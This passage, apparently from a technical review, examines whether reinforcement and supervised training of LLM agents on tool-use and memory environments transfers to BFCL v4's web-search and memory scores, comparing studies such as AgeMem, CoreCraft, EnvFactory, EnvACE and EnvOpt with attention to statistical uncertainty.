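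Lin and colleagues, Lv and colleagues and *Live API-Bench* have all renamed tools to test whether a model has learned particular names. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a stricter test that also rewords the tools' descriptions and shuffles their arguments. A separate condition adds two or three similar tools. For BFCL v4, a team could give the search and memory functions random names and retest the base and trained models. If the trained model kept its lead, familiar names could not be the reason.

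A team can count invalid outputs without any new training, and without new runs if it has kept its test logs. When Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor added functions, wrong syntax accounted for none of the new failures in most models but 33% of them in o1-mini. Lv and colleagues record invalid calls as a share of all calls, and Chen and colleagues count the answers that fail only because of the key. Counting invalid web searches would show whether a trained model finds answers in a larger share of its valid searches or just completes more searches.

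## Memory tasks: missing skill or unfamiliar tools

Counting invalid calls matters even more on the memory test because a model has to write to a store before it can read from it. Memory skill is knowing what to save, keeping it when space runs short and finding it when a question requires it. Tool familiarity is how easily a model writes correct calls to a particular store. BFCL v4's memory score depends on both and doesn't separate them.

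*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports an extreme case. An RL-trained version of Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model specialised in mathematical proofs, scored near zero on BFCL v4's memory tasks, in line with its inability to produce valid calls. Further training on just 100 examples of tool use in Lean, a proof-checking language, raised its score on simple Python calls from 46.5% to 94.75%, and on the base multi-turn tasks from 0% to 19%. With 18,000 examples, the multi-turn score was only 14%. A hundred examples can hardly have taught the model function calling from scratch, so they probably restored an ability that the specialisation had suppressed. The original memory score therefore reflected the model's trouble with calls and showed almost nothing about its memory skill. The Lean training also lowered the score on non-live items where no function fits, from 91.25% to 21.67%.

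### Keeping notes in ordinary files

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, asked whether a model learns to keep notes more easily with tools it already knows. They used RL to train Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in four environments. In Shop, the agent makes six related purchases, and later purchases may depend on a colour or flavour established earlier. In Coding, it fixes software bugs. In DeepResearch, it answers questions from a fixed collection of web pages, and in AutoResearch, it builds small machine-learning models.

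When the conversation gets too long, or a shopping session ends, the environment prompts the model to write a continuation note of at most 8,192 bytes. It then clears the conversation but keeps the model's files. The new conversation doesn't include the note, so the model has to open the file to read it. The model can also keep other notes, and it handles all of them with ordinary shell commands, the text commands programmers use to work with files. The rewards come from the tasks, with no bonus for good notes.

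Luo and colleagues then trained a variant that had to make every file change through `apply_patch`, a tool that takes edits in a special format. They also trained the same base model with the six memory tools of AgeMem, an earlier system. They tested all the models on the same 512 tasks.

| Memory tools and training | Shop | Coding | DeepResearch | AutoResearch | Average | Complete chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
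| Shell commands, untrained | 11.6% | 10.9% | 36.7% | 10.2% | 17.4% | – |
| Shell commands, trained | 97.1% | 26.6% | 55.5% | 38.3% | 54.4% | 20.9% |
| Patch tool, trained | 90.6% | 20.3% | 52.3% | 31.3% | 48.6% | 15.6% |
| AgeMem tools, same training | 16.7% | 26.6% | 28.1% | 29.7% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| AgeMem tools, AgeMem's own training | 59.3% | 25.0% | 47.7% | 22.7% | 38.7% | 14.1% |

In a complete chain, the model saved something beyond the required note, retrieved it later and used it in an action. The last column gives the share of attempts in the final quarter of training that included a complete chain.

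The untrained model scored only 17.4% even with familiar tools, so familiarity alone is not enough. Training taught the model to use the notes it saved to files, which Luo and colleagues confirmed by altering those files. When they erased the notes just after the conversation was first cleared, average success fell by 14.1 points. When they instead replaced the notes with those from a different task, it fell by 11.5 points.

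### Is the unfamiliar format the bottleneck?

After training, the software could not parse 11.7% of the patch variant's responses. For the shell variant, it could not parse 0.61% of responses over the whole training run and only one response in the last quarter, so the difference at the end of training is even larger than the two percentages alone would indicate. Luo and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is producing an unfamiliar format, since the patch tool itself is powerful.

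Badly formatted responses could plausibly lower success by using up actions. Each response counts as one of a limited number of actions, 40 in Coding, so a model with an 11.7% formatting failure rate would waste between four and five of them. The shell version already ran out of actions in 35 of its 94 failed Coding tasks.

However, the experiment changes more than the format. A single shell command can edit a file and run it, but with the patch tool, editing and running probably take separate responses. The variant also had to use the patch tool for code, so its losses in Coding and AutoResearch may have little to do with memory. Shop is a cleaner comparison because its files contain only notes, and success there still fell by 6.5 points.

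The 5.8-point gap could also be due to chance. Luo and colleagues trained the shell version five times, and its average had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across runs. They appear to have trained the patch variant once. If its results vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, and the observed gap is only 1.4 times that. The patch variant did worse in all four environments, which makes a real effect more likely, but one run isn't enough to confirm it.

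The gap is modest even if the tool's unfamiliarity explains all of it. The patch variant finished 31.2 points above the untrained model, or 84% of the shell version's gain, so an unfamiliar tool made learning harder but didn't prevent it. Training a third version with a tool that does exactly what the shell does but expects an unusual syntax could isolate the effect of the format.

### AgeMem's six tools

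*Agentic Memory* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgeMem, which gives a model tools to add, update, delete and retrieve entries in a long-term store, and to summarise or filter the current conversation. In Luo and colleagues' environments, the model trained with these tools tried to use them in only 53 of 261,941 responses and never completed a chain. Of those attempts, 49 were malformed, three only named a tool in prose and one ran.

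Luo and colleagues traced this to how likely the model was to produce each kind of call before training. They measured this as the average negative log probability per token, where a higher score means a less likely call. Reading a note with a shell command scored 0.076, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 93%. An AgeMem retrieval scored 0.474, or 62%. At these rates, a 20-token shell command would have a probability of about one in five, and an AgeMem call of the same length about one in 13,000. The gap in scores was much smaller for revising and removing entries.

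The tool's name doesn't explain the gap. Renaming the shell tool `tool_kappa` while keeping its description changed the surprise by at most 0.013 per token. Rewriting AgeMem's calls in the model's usual format closed only about a fifth of the gap for saving and slightly widened the gap for retrieving.

RL had almost nothing to reward, because there were only 45 attempts in the first quarter of training and nearly all were invalid. Yu and colleagues' own models used the same tools readily, which weakens the result as evidence against special memory tools in general. On HotpotQA, where each question requires several facts, an untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 7.5 memory calls per task and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made 4.33. The 7B model still made 3.93 calls after training that rewarded only its answers.

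Something in Luo and colleagues' setup must therefore have made the tools harder to use or easier to ignore. Possible causes include the prompt, the required call format, and the shell, which remained available in Coding and AutoResearch. The base models also differ. When Luo and colleagues used AgeMem's original three-stage training, which directly rewards good storage and retrieval, the average rose to 38.7% and the model completed chains in 14.1% of attempts, close to the patch variant's 15.6%. So a model can learn six unfamiliar tools if the training rewards it for using them.

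The model that never learned the AgeMem tools scored 26.6% in Coding, the same as the model that kept notes in files. Its gain there came from doing the task better, not from using the memory tools better. A function-calling model's gain on a memory test could likewise come from answering better from the same retrieved text.

After training, the model's DeepResearch score fell from 36.7% to 28.1%. AgeMem requires the model to shorten its own conversation, and in 33 of 128 tasks it didn't do so in time, which ended the attempt. In the other 95, it succeeded 37.9% of the time, about the same as before training. The model was no worse at answering questions, but it sometimes failed to use the memory system in time. A similar failure could explain a drop in a BFCL memory score after function-calling training.

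Yu and colleagues also report that gains from training transferred to other tasks. Training Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA raised its average score across that test and four simulated environments from 45.59% to 54.31%. Its score in ALFWorld, the household simulation, rose from 38.02% to 48.97%. They didn't train a version without memory tools, so some of the gain may come from RL training in general.

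### Training only the step at which memory is full

In *Critical-State RL*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked with BFCL's own memory tools. When the store is full, trying to add an entry returns an error message with an instruction to clear some entries. The model should remove an entry that is safe to lose, then add the new one. Repeating the failed call achieves nothing, and clearing the whole store deletes information needed to answer later questions.

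They trained only the response that follows this error. Under ordinary GRPO, a good decision at this point can receive a poor score because of an unrelated mistake later. Here the earlier conversation serves as fixed context, and the reward depends on the one response:

$$R = \text{keywords} + 0.1\,\text{memory type} + \text{procedure bonus} + \text{full-memory bonus}$$

GPT-4o chose the keywords in advance, picking two to five terms that any correct version of the entry must contain, including a negation such as the "not" in "not married". Each correct part of the procedure, such as removing before adding, adds 0.1. The full-memory part adds 0.2 for the result and adds or subtracts 0.2 depending on what the model removed. The total stays between −1 and 1. Regardless of the sum, clearing the whole store scores −1, and trying to add without removing anything scores −0.5.

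The reward appears to favour procedure over content. If the keyword score is the share of terms kept, a response that keeps half of them earns 0.5. The right memory type, one procedure bonus and both full-memory bonuses raise this to 1.1, which the limit cuts to 1, the most a response that kept every term could earn.

The team started with an unreleased version of Qwen3-235B-A22B that they had already trained on APIGen's function-calling data. They tested it on the full BFCL v4 memory test, including the storage, retrieval and answers that the training did not target. They also trained Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a smaller Google model, on a mix of storage and retrieval steps.

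| Store | Large Qwen model, before | After storage training | Gemma, before | After storage and retrieval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value | 11.48% | 41.94% | 36.8% | 47.1% |
| Vector | 43.35% | 45.16% | 28.4% | 56.8% |
| Recursive summary | 48.77% | 64.52% | 49.0% | 54.2% |
| Mean | 34.54% | 50.54% | 38.1% | 52.7% |

The large model's mean score rose by 16 points. Variation between runs can't explain the gain, because the starting score is the average of ten test runs with a standard deviation of 1.93 points. Even if the three stores amount to only 155 independent questions, the gain is almost three times its standard error. Its exact size is less certain, because the final scores come from one test of a checkpoint the team selected. Gemma's result is also the best from five data mixtures.

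After function-calling training, this model evidently still had a large gap in its ability to use memory. It could make valid calls but answered only about 18 of 155 questions with the key-value store. Learning how to handle a full memory raised that to 65. Much of this gain could come from familiarity with one rule of BFCL's store, since the training used the same instructions and error messages as the test. That rule can't explain the improvement with the recursive summary, because a running text has no separate entries to remove. There the model may have learned to preserve important details when it rewrites the text, which is closer to a general memory skill.

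A prompt might supply the same rule. *PORA*'s instructions tell the model not to retry when the archive is full, and to list the keys if a search finds nothing. Giving the large Qwen model those instructions without training it would show how many of the 16 points come from knowing the rules.

Gemma improved most with the vector store, where its correct answers rose from 44 to 88. That store depends heavily on searching, and Gemma's training included retrieval. The comparison with the larger model isn't controlled, but it fits the idea that saving and finding information are separate skills and that training can improve one without the other.

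### A transfer test outside memory

Chen and colleagues ran a transfer experiment with different training material, but it concerned missing functions, not memory. In these BFCL tasks, a function is withheld and then appears one turn later. They trained NVIDIA's Nemotron-Super-120B on the response before the function appears. The reward multiplies a score for not changing anything too early by a score for making the right call once the function is available.

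Training on independently designed tasks set in a hospital ward raised accuracy on BFCL's missing-function tasks from 0.425 to 0.475 (from 85 to 95 of 200 tasks). Training on a home-buying version of BFCL, which has the same tool interfaces under new names, raised it by a similar amount, from 0.408 to 0.452. The similarity suggests that the model learned when to wait and not just BFCL's conventions. But the hospital-ward gain is only about one standard error if the results before and after training are independent, and Chen and colleagues found that Nemotron's scores can vary by 3 to 5 points between runs of the same model.

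A test with Gemma gives clearer evidence about wording. Training the model on the response that follows the function's return raised accuracy from 14% to 27% with BFCL's standard announcement. Chen and colleagues then replaced the announcement with "I adjusted things on my end", which the model had not seen in training. Accuracy rose from 9.5% to 22.5%, the same gain of 13 points. Which response was trained mattered more than the wording. Training the response before the function's return lowered accuracy from 14% to 9.5%, so practice on the same tasks can also hurt.

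There is no equivalent experiment for memory, such as one that trains a model on one kind of store, with its own limits and error messages, and tests it on another. The 16-point gain is therefore good evidence that a short, specific lesson can raise a BFCL memory score, but weak evidence that the lesson would help with an unfamiliar store.

### Long texts instead of function calls

Alibaba's Tongyi Lab trained *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) to reason over long texts, and the training included no function calling. The lab started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 and used RL on 14,100 questions about code, research papers, company reports, novels and simulated dialogues. The average input was 34,231 tokens. In one stage, the model read a document in pieces and kept rewriting a short memory of what it had read.

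| BFCL v4 memory | Before | After | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value | 10.97% | 16.77% | 17 → 26 of 155 |
| Vector | 16.13% | 16.77% | 25 → 26 of 155 |
| Recursive summary | 41.94% | 40.00% | 65 → 62 of 155 |
| Mean | 23.01% | 24.52% | 107 → 114 of 465 |

The mean rose by seven correct answers, the same number FunReason-MT gained after training on function calls. The models differ too much in size and type for a close comparison, but a gain this small doesn't show that function-calling practice in particular caused it. The gain may not come from training at all. Even the key-value gain, which Tongyi Lab singles out as evidence of transfer, is only about 1.5 standard errors.

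The same training raised the score much more on LongMemEval, a test of answering questions about long chat histories, from 60.80% to 76.40%. LongMemEval doesn't require the model to manage a store through BFCL's tools. The model evidently became much better at finding information in a long conversation, but this barely helped when it had to decide what to save and call tools to get it back. Even practice at rewriting a running memory didn't raise the recursive-summary score, although the two tasks look alike. During that practice the model already knows the question while it reads, whereas in the recursive-summary test it must guess what someone will ask later.

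*AgenticQwen* attributes its gains on BFCL memory to better multi-step reasoning. But QwenLong-L1.5 was trained extensively to reason over long material and gained little, so practice with tools may have contributed more to AgenticQwen's improvement than that explanation implies.

### Finding the cause of a rise or fall

A simple model of the memory score is the product of three proportions:

$$S \approx s \times r \times u$$

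Here $s$ is the share of questions for which the model saved the necessary fact, $r$ is the share of those facts that it retrieved, and $u$ is the share of retrieved facts that it turned into a correct answer. If each is 0.6, the score is about 22%. Halving any one of them halves the score, so you can't tell from the total which step failed. Invalid calls lower $s$ or $r$ even when the model chose sensibly what to save or look for.

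FunReason-MT scored zero on the vector store in Xu and colleagues' tests, possibly because it made poor choices about what to save or search for, or because its calls were in the wrong format. Adding a few examples of correct memory calls to the prompt would help to distinguish these causes. If the score then rose, the likely cause would be that the calls were unfamiliar. If the calls were already valid and the score stayed at zero, the model would more likely be saving the wrong information or searching badly.

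Large gains are just as ambiguous. Hao and colleagues' 14-point gain with HardGen is about as large as the gain from training one full-memory step. HardGen may have taught Llama to manage information in general, or only to respond sensibly to the error message it gets when the store is full. Readers could check the logs to see how often the model met that error and what it did next.

Luo and colleagues' test of erasing the notes would also work on BFCL. A team could empty the store after the first stage and then ask the questions. Any correct answers would come from guessing or general knowledge. Subtracting them from the base and trained models' scores would leave the part of the gain that depends on what the model saved.

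## Training in many simulated workplaces and tool sets

Most of the training so far has used only one benchmark's simulated software or one kind of memory store. A model that practises in many environments gains less from memorising the conventions of any one of them, so varied training might produce skills that also help with web search and memory. Some teams have added variety by generating many environments, and others by building a single workplace in great detail. Few of them have published separate scores for web search and memory.

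### AgentScaler: function calls as reads and writes

Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, treat every function call as an operation on a database. Checking an order reads a record, and cancelling the order writes to one. Tools from very different businesses then have the same underlying structure, so software can generate them in large numbers. The team at Alibaba used this idea to train a family of models called AgentScaler:

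1. They collected over 30,000 functions and linked those whose parameters had similar meanings. A clustering algorithm divided the linked functions into more than 1,000 domains.
2. For each domain, they generated a database structure and wrote each function as Python code that acts on it.
3. To make a task, they filled the database with starting records, followed a path through the linked functions and ran each call. This gave them a correct sequence of calls and a correct final state.
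4. A simulated user then asked an agent for the same outcome. They kept the trajectory if the database ended in the correct state. If the task only read data, the calls had to match the correct sequence exactly.

They kept trajectories in which some calls failed if the agent still finished the task. A model trained to imitate these trajectories can learn to recover from errors. This ability may also have helped Llama with web search after Environment Tuning.

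The training was SFT only, first on general domains and then on selected ones. It raised Qwen3-8B's score from 23.5% to 45.4% on the telecoms tasks in τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. However, these tasks may be similar to the training tasks. Fang, Cai and colleagues say that the databases and code their method generated for domains in τ-bench, the benchmark's predecessor, closely matched the official ones.

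Their out-of-distribution test is the Chinese version of ACEBench, a function-calling benchmark that they also used in English. This is near transfer, because the test has the same kind of task in a different language. The overall score rose by 21.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 2.4 for the 8-billion and 7.3 for the 30-billion. The largest gain may partly reflect a weak baseline. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 34.7% on ordinary Chinese requests, against 80.3% for the 8-billion one, yet it beat the 8-billion one on τ-bench's shop tasks (59.1% to 45.2%). The smaller model therefore probably had trouble with ACEBench's format as well as its tasks.

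### EnvFactory: 85 environments from real documentation

AgentScaler starts from existing function descriptions, while *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a web search for services worth simulating. One language-model agent looks for gaps in the collection, reads documentation online and drafts a set of tools. A second agent designs the database and writes the code, and a third tests it and returns error reports until the tools work. The process produced 85 environments with 842 tools, in areas such as finance, travel and office work. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software.

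The tasks contain hidden steps, much like FunReason-MT's hard queries. For example, a hotel booking might need a `hotel_id`, which no user would know, so the method adds an earlier call that lists hotels and their identifiers. It then rewrites the user's request to leave out details that the model can work out.

Xu, Wang and colleagues used 1,622 of the resulting dialogues for SFT and another 953 for RL. The RL reward combines two measures of success and a penalty for unnecessarily long sequences of calls:

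$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}}$$

Here $R_{\text{traj}}$ measures how well the calls match the reference, and $R_{\text{state}}$ measures whether the database ends in the right state. Equal weights ($\alpha = 0.5$) worked best. Rewarding only the calls penalises valid alternatives to the reference, and correct lookups get no credit if only the final state is rewarded.

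The team compared their model with two others trained on more environments. *EnvScaler* (2026) plans each environment's states, rules and operations, turns the plan into a program, and breaks each task into a checklist with a function to verify each item. *Agent World Model* (2026), or AWM, trained on 526 environments that store their states in databases. All the models below start from Qwen3-8B. MCP-Atlas tests models on real MCP servers, and VitaBench simulates services such as food delivery and travel booking.

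| Training | Environments | Tasks | BFCL v3 multi-turn | MCP-Atlas | τ²-bench | VitaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.25 | 5.15 | 32.30 | 16.70 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 42.25 | 6.19 | 28.42 | 16.48 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 51.88 | 9.62 | 34.30 | 18.67 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 49.00 | 13.75 | 33.67 | 18.67 |

The number of environments doesn't predict the gain, since AWM had the most and improved the least. AWM may also have been at a disadvantage in this comparison. AWM's own tests adapted each benchmark so that the model reached every tool through two general ones, `list_tools` and `call_tool`. If the model was trained with the same interface, it would have faced an unfamiliar one when other teams tested it.

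Xu, Wang and colleagues also trained on random subsets of 50 and 75 environments and found that BFCL v3 scores rose with the number of environments. But fewer environments presumably meant fewer dialogues too, so the trend may come from the amount of training rather than the variety of environments. Holding the number of dialogues fixed would separate the two. Xi and colleagues' mixed training over five environments is a more controlled test of breadth.

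Another EnvFactory experiment suggests that much of the gain comes from a small share of the training data. SFT on only 250 dialogues raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on BFCL v3's multi-turn tasks from 33.50% to 41.25%, and SFT on all 1,622 raised it to 44.25%. The first 250 produced nearly three-quarters of the SFT gain, which is more than one would expect if each new environment taught a substantial new skill. The model may mostly have been learning how to conduct a multi-turn dialogue with tools.

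The results on τ²-bench were uneven too. EnvFactory raised the 8-billion-parameter model's airline score from 32% to 44% but lowered its telecoms score from 21.93% to 13.16%. EnvScaler also lowered the telecoms score, to 15.79%. None of these tests covers BFCL's web search or memory tasks.

### CoreCraft: one company in detail

Surge AI, which sells training data and environments, took the opposite approach. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated seller of computer parts where the agent works in customer support. The simulation has 23 tools and over 2,500 records, including orders, warranties, support tickets and rules about which parts fit together. Experts wrote the tasks and the criteria for marking each one.

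The environment imitates some of the messiness of real company data. In one task, the agent has to find every November order for a product, but the search tool returns at most ten results and doesn't indicate that there are more. GPT-5.2 got ten orders, going back only to 18 November, and treated them as the full list. In another task, it searched the help articles for general advice about monitors instead of first looking up which monitor the customer had bought. A model that learned to avoid these mistakes could plausibly become better at web search.

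Mehta and colleagues used GRPO to train GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 tasks. A language model checked each final answer against the task's criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria the answer met. Training once on each task raised the score on 150 held-in tasks from 25.37% to 36.76%. This score is the percentage of tasks where the answer met every criterion.

The model also improved on tests outside CoreCraft. The most demanding was Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks, such as managing servers and marking coursework, across 32 applications. The model's score there rose from 18.8% to 25.6%, or from about 20 tasks to 28. Its score on τ²-bench's shop tasks rose from 68.7% to 76.1%. On BFCL, its score rose from 91.0% to 95.5% for parallel calls and from 91.5% to 93.5% for simple calls.

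The Toolathlon gain is the best evidence of transfer here, because most of its tasks have little to do with customer support. Mehta and colleagues ran the test three times, and the gain is about three times the baseline's run-to-run standard deviation of 2.2 points. The model also solved 19 tasks in all three runs, up from 10. It is less certain that the gain would be as large on other tasks of the same kind, because with only 108 tasks, the standard error could be as high as 5.6 points.

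The gain on τ²-bench is transfer to a more similar task, because both environments involve customer support for a shop. Mehta and colleagues give no results for τ²-bench's airline or telecoms tasks, or for BFCL's multi-turn, web search and memory tasks, so training could have had no effect on performance there or made it worse.

The CoreCraft paper suggests that the environment's quality, diversity and realism explain the transfer, but it leaves the test of this, training on a simpler version of CoreCraft, to future work. A less realistic environment with equally long tasks and equally detailed marking might have worked just as well.

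### Surge AI's second run

In a later 2026 experiment, Surge AI trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on tasks in 27 categories, including spreadsheets, calendars, file systems and search. Most tasks take at least 25 to 40 turns. The base model completed too few of them for RL to work well, so the company began with SFT. It also replaced a pass-or-fail reward with a score for the fraction of criteria met, which increased the share of training tasks that produced any reward from 16.8% to 82.7%.

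The held-in score rose by 17.3 points. Toolathlon rose by 9.6 points, τ²-bench by 5.3 and the overall BFCL v4 score by 3.5. The table compares the held-out shares of the two runs:

| Training | Test | Gain (points) | Share of held-in gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft (held-in gain 11.39) | τ²-bench, shop | 7.4 | 65% |
| | Toolathlon | 6.8 | 60% |
| | BFCL parallel calls | 4.5 | 40% |
| | BFCL simple calls | 2.0 | 18% |
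| Second run (held-in gain 17.3) | Toolathlon | 9.6 | 55% |
| | τ²-bench | 5.3 | 31% |
| | BFCL v4 overall | 3.5 | 20% |

These shares are far above the 8.7% that Xi and colleagues found after training a small Qwen model in WebShop. CoreCraft's BFCL shares would probably be even higher if the base model had not already scored above 90%.

How much of this is far transfer depends on how different the tests are from the training tasks. In the second run, Toolathlon can't be very different, because Surge AI's training collection is called "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon" and, like the benchmark, consists of long office and technical tasks that combine several MCP tools, with programs that check the result. Surge AI considers the two disjoint and did not use the benchmark to design rewards or choose a checkpoint, which rules out some direct forms of tuning. But given the shared name and structure,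 the collection was probably modelled on the benchmark. Counting the applications and tools they share would show how much overlap remains.

In one held-in task, the agent has to read four reports, compare them with a library catalogue and write a list of changes to a file. The base model and the SFT model gathered the right evidence but never wrote the file, while the model trained with RL wrote it and checked the contents. This suggests that RL may have taught the model to finish tasks, which could help in almost any environment, including one where the agent has to save notes.

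*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for programming. RL on 1,700 coding tasks raised Kimi K2.7 Code's scores on outside coding benchmarks, and comparisons of its trajectories suggest that the model learned how to finish tasks more than it gained new knowledge. Working longer does not explain both models' gains, because the coding model's median fell from 150 steps to 98 on one benchmark, while the CoreCraft model's average on Toolathlon rose from 27.9 turns to 33.2.

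Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that its environments teach general skills. Its results are still informative because it published base scores or gains for several outside tests. But other teams have had less incentive to look for tests on which the training fails than Surge has had to show that it works.

### What an overall BFCL score hides

Surge AI's 3.5-point gain on BFCL v4 is weak evidence about web search or memory. Multi-turn tasks count for 30% of the overall score, so the whole gain could come from a rise of about 12 points in those tasks alone, or from a rise of 17.5 points in web search alone.

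*EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists the component scores that make up the total for several models. Its method, also called EnvACE, trains a model without any external environment. After each tool call, the model itself writes the response it expects from the tool, then continues from that response. A language model or a program grades the whole attempt, and the reward trains both the calls and the imagined responses.

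Each score below is an average of four runs, with the change from the Qwen3 model of the same size in brackets.

| Model | Web search | Memory | Multi-turn | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.63 | 22.15 | 42.09 | 44.04 |
| EnvScaler-8B | 15.38 (+4.75) | 19.52 (−2.63) | 52.25 (+10.16) | 47.07 (+3.03) |
| AWM-8B | 15.00 (+4.37) | 19.46 (−2.69) | 42.81 (+0.72) | 44.29 (+0.25) |
| EnvACE-8B | 12.25 (+1.62) | 24.03 (+1.88) | 45.29 (+3.20) | 46.04 (+2.00) |
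| Qwen3-4B | 8.25 | 20.86 | 37.25 | 41.80 |
| EnvACE-4B | 12.75 (+4.50) | 24.74 (+3.88) | 29.63 (−7.62) | 41.88 (+0.08) |

None of the 8-billion-parameter models gained much overall. EnvScaler gained the most, at 3 points, and its multi-turn improvement accounts for all of that. Web search added almost another point, but losses on memory and on items where no function fits cancelled it out.

AWM's total barely moved, although its web search score rose nearly as much as EnvScaler's. The total is even more misleading for the smaller EnvACE model, whose web search and memory scores both rose by about 4 points while its multi-turn score fell by almost 8. Someone who saw only the overall scores would conclude that EnvScaler's training transferred and that the smaller EnvACE model learned nothing, even though their web search gains were nearly equal.

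The web search gains are modest evidence of transfer. A gain of 4.75 points is between 1 and 1.4 standard errors, depending on how independent the two search settings are, though averaging four runs reduces the error somewhat. All the trained models in the table improved, but they answered the same questions and three share a baseline, so their gains aren't independent evidence. The memory changes are smaller and go in both directions. There is no sign that training in hundreds of environments improves memory, and EnvScaler and AWM may have made it slightly worse.

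The improvement from EnvACE also suggests that a small gain doesn't require practice with real tool results, since this model received no responses from working software during training. It had no real search results to learn from, so if the web search gain is real, it may come from better planning or more persistent calling.

A tool-trained model's score can depend heavily on the test. Xu, Yao and colleagues also tested Simulator-8B, which was trained on responses that a language model invented. It scored 38.5% on τ²-bench, compared with 30.0% for Qwen3-8B, but only 1.47% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks and 32.46% on its non-live single calls. It did better than Qwen3-8B on items where the model should make no call, so BFCL's software may have been unable to parse many of its calls.

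*Agent-World* (2026) repeatedly tests a model, diagnoses its weaknesses and generates new tasks to address them. Two rounds raised the overall BFCL v4 score of its 14-billion-parameter model from 52.4% to 55.8% and that of EnvScaler-8B from 47.6% to 50.0%. Improvements of 11 and 8 points in multi-turn calls alone could account for these respective gains, so by themselves they are not evidence of better search or memory.

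When to stop training also matters. In *LegoEnv* (2026), which builds environments from reusable parts, the model saved at step 200 scored 1.9 points higher on AutomationBench than the one saved at step 240. The later model scored 1.9 points higher on MCP-Mark, a test with real MCP servers, and 1.6 points higher on BFCL v4. Differences this small may be chance, but a team that picks a checkpoint by its score on the main benchmark could easily overstate or understate transfer to the others.

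Apparent transfer sometimes comes from including the tested tasks in training. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reports large gains on mathematics and search after training in simulated tool environments, but the training also included 4,000 mathematics and search examples, so the search gain is partly on a kind of task the model was trained on.

### EnvOpt: environments designed for three benchmarks

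RODS replaced individual problems as the model improved. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole environments, using an AI agent to revise them between rounds of training. The agent reads the model's attempts at benchmark tasks, identifies the model's mistakes and writes new environments to correct them. After a round of GRPO, the agent reviews the rewards and new benchmark scores before planning the next round.

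The target benchmarks are τ²-bench, AppWorld (a set of simulated phone and web applications) and BFCL v4 (multi-turn tasks only). The agent saw results from one part of each benchmark, and the final scores come from tasks it did not see. This split protects against copying test questions, but the benchmarks are effectively held-in because the environments target them.

When one set of environments had to serve all three, the average gain was 7.56 points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 6.58 for an 8-billion one. Huang and colleagues then tested both models on ACEBench and API-Bank, which had not guided the training. The smaller model gained 0.56 points on ACEBench and 5.87 on API-Bank, and the larger gained 4.17 and 1.13. These gains average 3.2 points for the smaller model and 2.7 for the larger, about 40% of each model's average gain on the original three.

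That agreement is weaker than it looks, because each model improved most on a different benchmark. API-Bank scores also depend heavily on format, as Chen, Chen and Kong's experiment showed, so training that slightly changed how the smaller model writes its calls could account for much of its gain. Both outside tests are function-calling benchmarks, so they provide no evidence about web search or memory.

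As a control, an ordinary coding agent using GPT-6 Astra built environments for the same benchmarks without EnvOpt's procedure. Only 21.4% of its tasks produced the varied rewards that GRPO needs, compared with 58.5% for EnvOpt. Some of its environments also contained mistakes, such as a checker that rewarded the wrong outcome, which can teach a model the wrong behaviour even when the environment runs without errors. Training on the coding agent's environments lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's τ²-bench score by 14.15 points.

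Huang and colleagues also trained the same base models on 3,000 tasks from each of AWM and EnvScaler. Average scores changed little for the two smaller models, but AWM's tasks lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's average by 10.08 points. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, EnvScaler's data raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 0.92 points. Yet the public EnvScaler model scored more than 10 points higher than Qwen3-8B in both the EnvFactory and EnvACE comparisons. It had trained on many more tasks, so its gain evidently depends on the amount and method of training as well as the environments.

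### Does practice at search improve other tool use?

If agents learn a broad ability to plan and finish tasks, transfer should work in both directions, so training on search should also improve general tool use. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, includes a relevant comparison.

DeepSeek starts each synthetic environment with a type of task, such as planning a trip. An agent gathers data from the internet, puts it in a database and writes tools for reading it. It then creates a task, a solution that uses only those tools and a program that checks the answer. In one example, the user wants a three-day itinerary with no repeated city, hotel or restaurant, and the limit on meal costs depends on the hotel's price. Such a plan is hard to find but easy to check. The agent makes the tasks progressively harder, and DeepSeek keeps those its model solves at least once in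 100 attempts. The final set has 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

DeepSeek took a version of its model that had received only SFT and trained it with RL on these synthetic tasks alone. Its scores rose substantially on τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, another benchmark with real MCP servers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an earlier model whose RL covered only code and search, showed no improvement on those benchmarks. It also solved only 12% of a sample of the synthetic tasks, compared with 62% for GPT-5. RL on code and search evidently didn't give the model a general ability to use unfamiliar tools.

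The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek doesn't establish that the two models started from the same checkpoint or received similar amounts of RL, and it presents the benchmark results only in a chart. The synthetic tasks also resemble the tests more closely than code and search do, since they consist of calls to purpose-built functions. The results are evidence against transfer from search to function calling, but they don't show whether training on function calling improves search, because DeepSeek did not report how the model trained only on synthetic tasks performed at web research.

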